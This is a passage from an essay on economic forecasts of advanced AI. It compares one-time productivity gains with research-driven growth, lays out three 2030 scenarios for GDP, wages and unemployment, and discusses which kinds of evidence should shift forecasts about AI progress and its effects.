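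Both headline figures depend on machines that can do all or nearly all work, including research. In GATE, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, so doubting that AI will ever do everything isn't enough reason to dismiss such growth. However, GATE's growth at that stage occurs while automation is still advancing and investment is enormous.

To see why research matters, compare a one-time gain with faster growth. In 2023, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek supposed that AI makes mental work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy. Output then rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent, over about ten years. After that, growth goes back to its old rate unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. They considered a case in which it adds one percentage point a year. If productivity would otherwise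 grow by 1.5 percent a year, the results are:

| | Output per hour after 20 years (today = 100) | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 135 | 181 |
| One-time gain of 18% | 159 | 214 |
| One-time gain plus one extra point of growth a year | 193 | 317 |

Here, a belief about whether machines are mimics does affect an economic forecast. A machine that can handle only familiar work could deliver the whole 18 percent, since most paid mental work may be familiar. But once it has taken over that work, it has nothing left to speed up. Growth can keep accelerating only if extra output pays for more research and that research produces ideas that raise output again. The number of human researchers grows slowly, so machines would have to do most of the research.

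The Riemann proof shows that language models can find something new, at least in mathematics. But software can check proofs, and mathematics needs no laboratory. Models did much worse on Epoch AI's own research tasks. Someone can reasonably believe that AI will prove many new theorems and still doubt that it can do the research needed for better batteries or drugs.

Even a machine without ideas of its own could help human researchers by doing their routine work. Baily and co-authors thought that such help would raise growth "in perpetuity". Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume instead that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In their model, a lasting increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas in the long run by

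Δ ln *A* ≈ 0.35 × Δ ln *R*

where *A* is the stock of ideas and *R* here is the effort that goes into research. If effort doubles and stays there, the stock ends up about 27 percent higher than it would have been, after several decades, and growth returns to its old rate. Research help from AI is then another one-time gain, though a slow one. To raise growth permanently, research effort has to keep growing faster than before.

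### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The same September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute gives three scenarios for how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. They differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how much firms use it for those tasks and how much it helps. The first three rows of the table are assumptions and the rest are results.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
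|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
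| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

"Office workers" here also includes managers, teachers and doctors. Employment in this group falls by more than a fifth in the extreme scenario, which is the source of the headlines about one in five white-collar jobs.

Almost none of the growth comes from new ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than without AI. Growth reaches 15 percent because machines take over existing work and the economy adds a great deal of equipment. So a very competent mimic could give the United States its fastest growth since the Second World War, provided about half of all office work is familiar enough for it, but it couldn't sustain that growth once it ran out of such work. The model leaves out robots. Korinek and colleagues warn that it also leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation,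 so it may underestimate the effect of new ideas.

These results are hard to reconcile with the surveyed economists' forecasts. The economists imagined machines that beat people at most mental and physical work by 2030, and their median forecast for growth around that year was 3.3 percent. Anthropic's extreme scenario has weaker machines and growth of 15.4 percent. Much of the difference must come from adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10 percent of the work it could affect. If AI could affect half of all tasks in 2030 but people still used it for only 10 percent of them, it would do 5 percent of the economy's work, about the same as in the modest scenario.

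The same AI can also lead to very different outcomes for jobs, so even a perfect forecast of AI isn't enough to predict unemployment. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly office wages fall when employers need fewer people. If wages adjust immediately, unemployment is 3.1 percent, but office wages are 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, office wages barely change, but unemployment is 15.2 percent.

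Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the table is only half of a forecast. Suppose a reader gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent. Expected growth is then

0.60 × 2.4 + 0.30 × 5.4 + 0.10 × 15.4 ≈ 4.6 percent

This average is nearly twice the growth in the scenario the reader considers most likely, and it matches none of the three scenarios. It poorly describes what the reader thinks will happen, though it can be useful to someone who has to set aside money for unemployment benefits.

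### Which evidence should move which forecast

In *Position*, the economist Yong Suk Lee (2026) separates three questions: what AI can do, whether firms adopt it, and what then happens to employment and wages. Lee stresses that capability does not imply adoption. New evidence usually bears on one of these questions much more than on the others.

| New evidence | Chance of rapid progress | Expected effects of rapid progress |
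|---|---|---|
| AI beats human researchers at projects that take a month | Much higher | Little change |
| A robot can do chores in homes it has never seen | Much higher | Little change |
| Firms quickly hand over most of the work that AI can do | Little change | Larger |
| Laid-off office workers take much longer than usual to find other kinds of work | Little change | Larger |
| GDP growth rises by a point for one year | Little change | Little change |

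A small pilot study by METR, which tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute supports the first row. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When both groups were told to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long projects, their medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so learning that this had happened would settle most of their disagreement about progress.

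It would not settle their dispute about the consequences. The experts gave extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance above 18 percent, while the superforecasters gave them less than half a percent. The gap remained even on the assumption that AI progress had already sped up threefold or tenfold. The exact figures mean little with 18 participants, but the pattern is the same as among Karger's economists.

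Evidence about the effects of today's AI is less informative about the effects of much better AI. The gap in young people's employment is some evidence about *N*, the forecast for a world without rapid progress. It is weaker evidence about *R*, because a machine that takes over a junior employee's paperwork may affect employment very differently from one that can replace the whole department.

Adoption will probably distinguish Anthropic's three scenarios before output or unemployment does. All three start in mid-2026 with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work, and they barely differ in GDP or unemployment until after 2027. But the curves that Korinek and colleagues assume imply that by January 2028 AI will be doing about 2 percent of the work in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. A good survey of how people spend their working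 hours could detect the difference.

How much a piece of evidence should change someone's forecast also depends on what they already believe. Suppose a new result is eight times as likely if rapid progress is coming as if it isn't. The first of the two invented forecasters should raise the chance of rapid progress from 5 to 30 percent, which lowers the overall forecast for participation from 58.3 to about 55. The second should raise the chance from 60 to 92 percent, but this lowers the overall forecast only to about 57.

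Evidence about effects matters more to the second forecaster. If both forecasters lower *R* by 10 points, the first's overall figure falls by half a point and the second's by 6. Someone who dismisses language models as mimics therefore has most to learn from tests of what the models can do, while someone convinced that very capable machines are coming has more to learn from how firms use them and what happens to the people whose work they take over.
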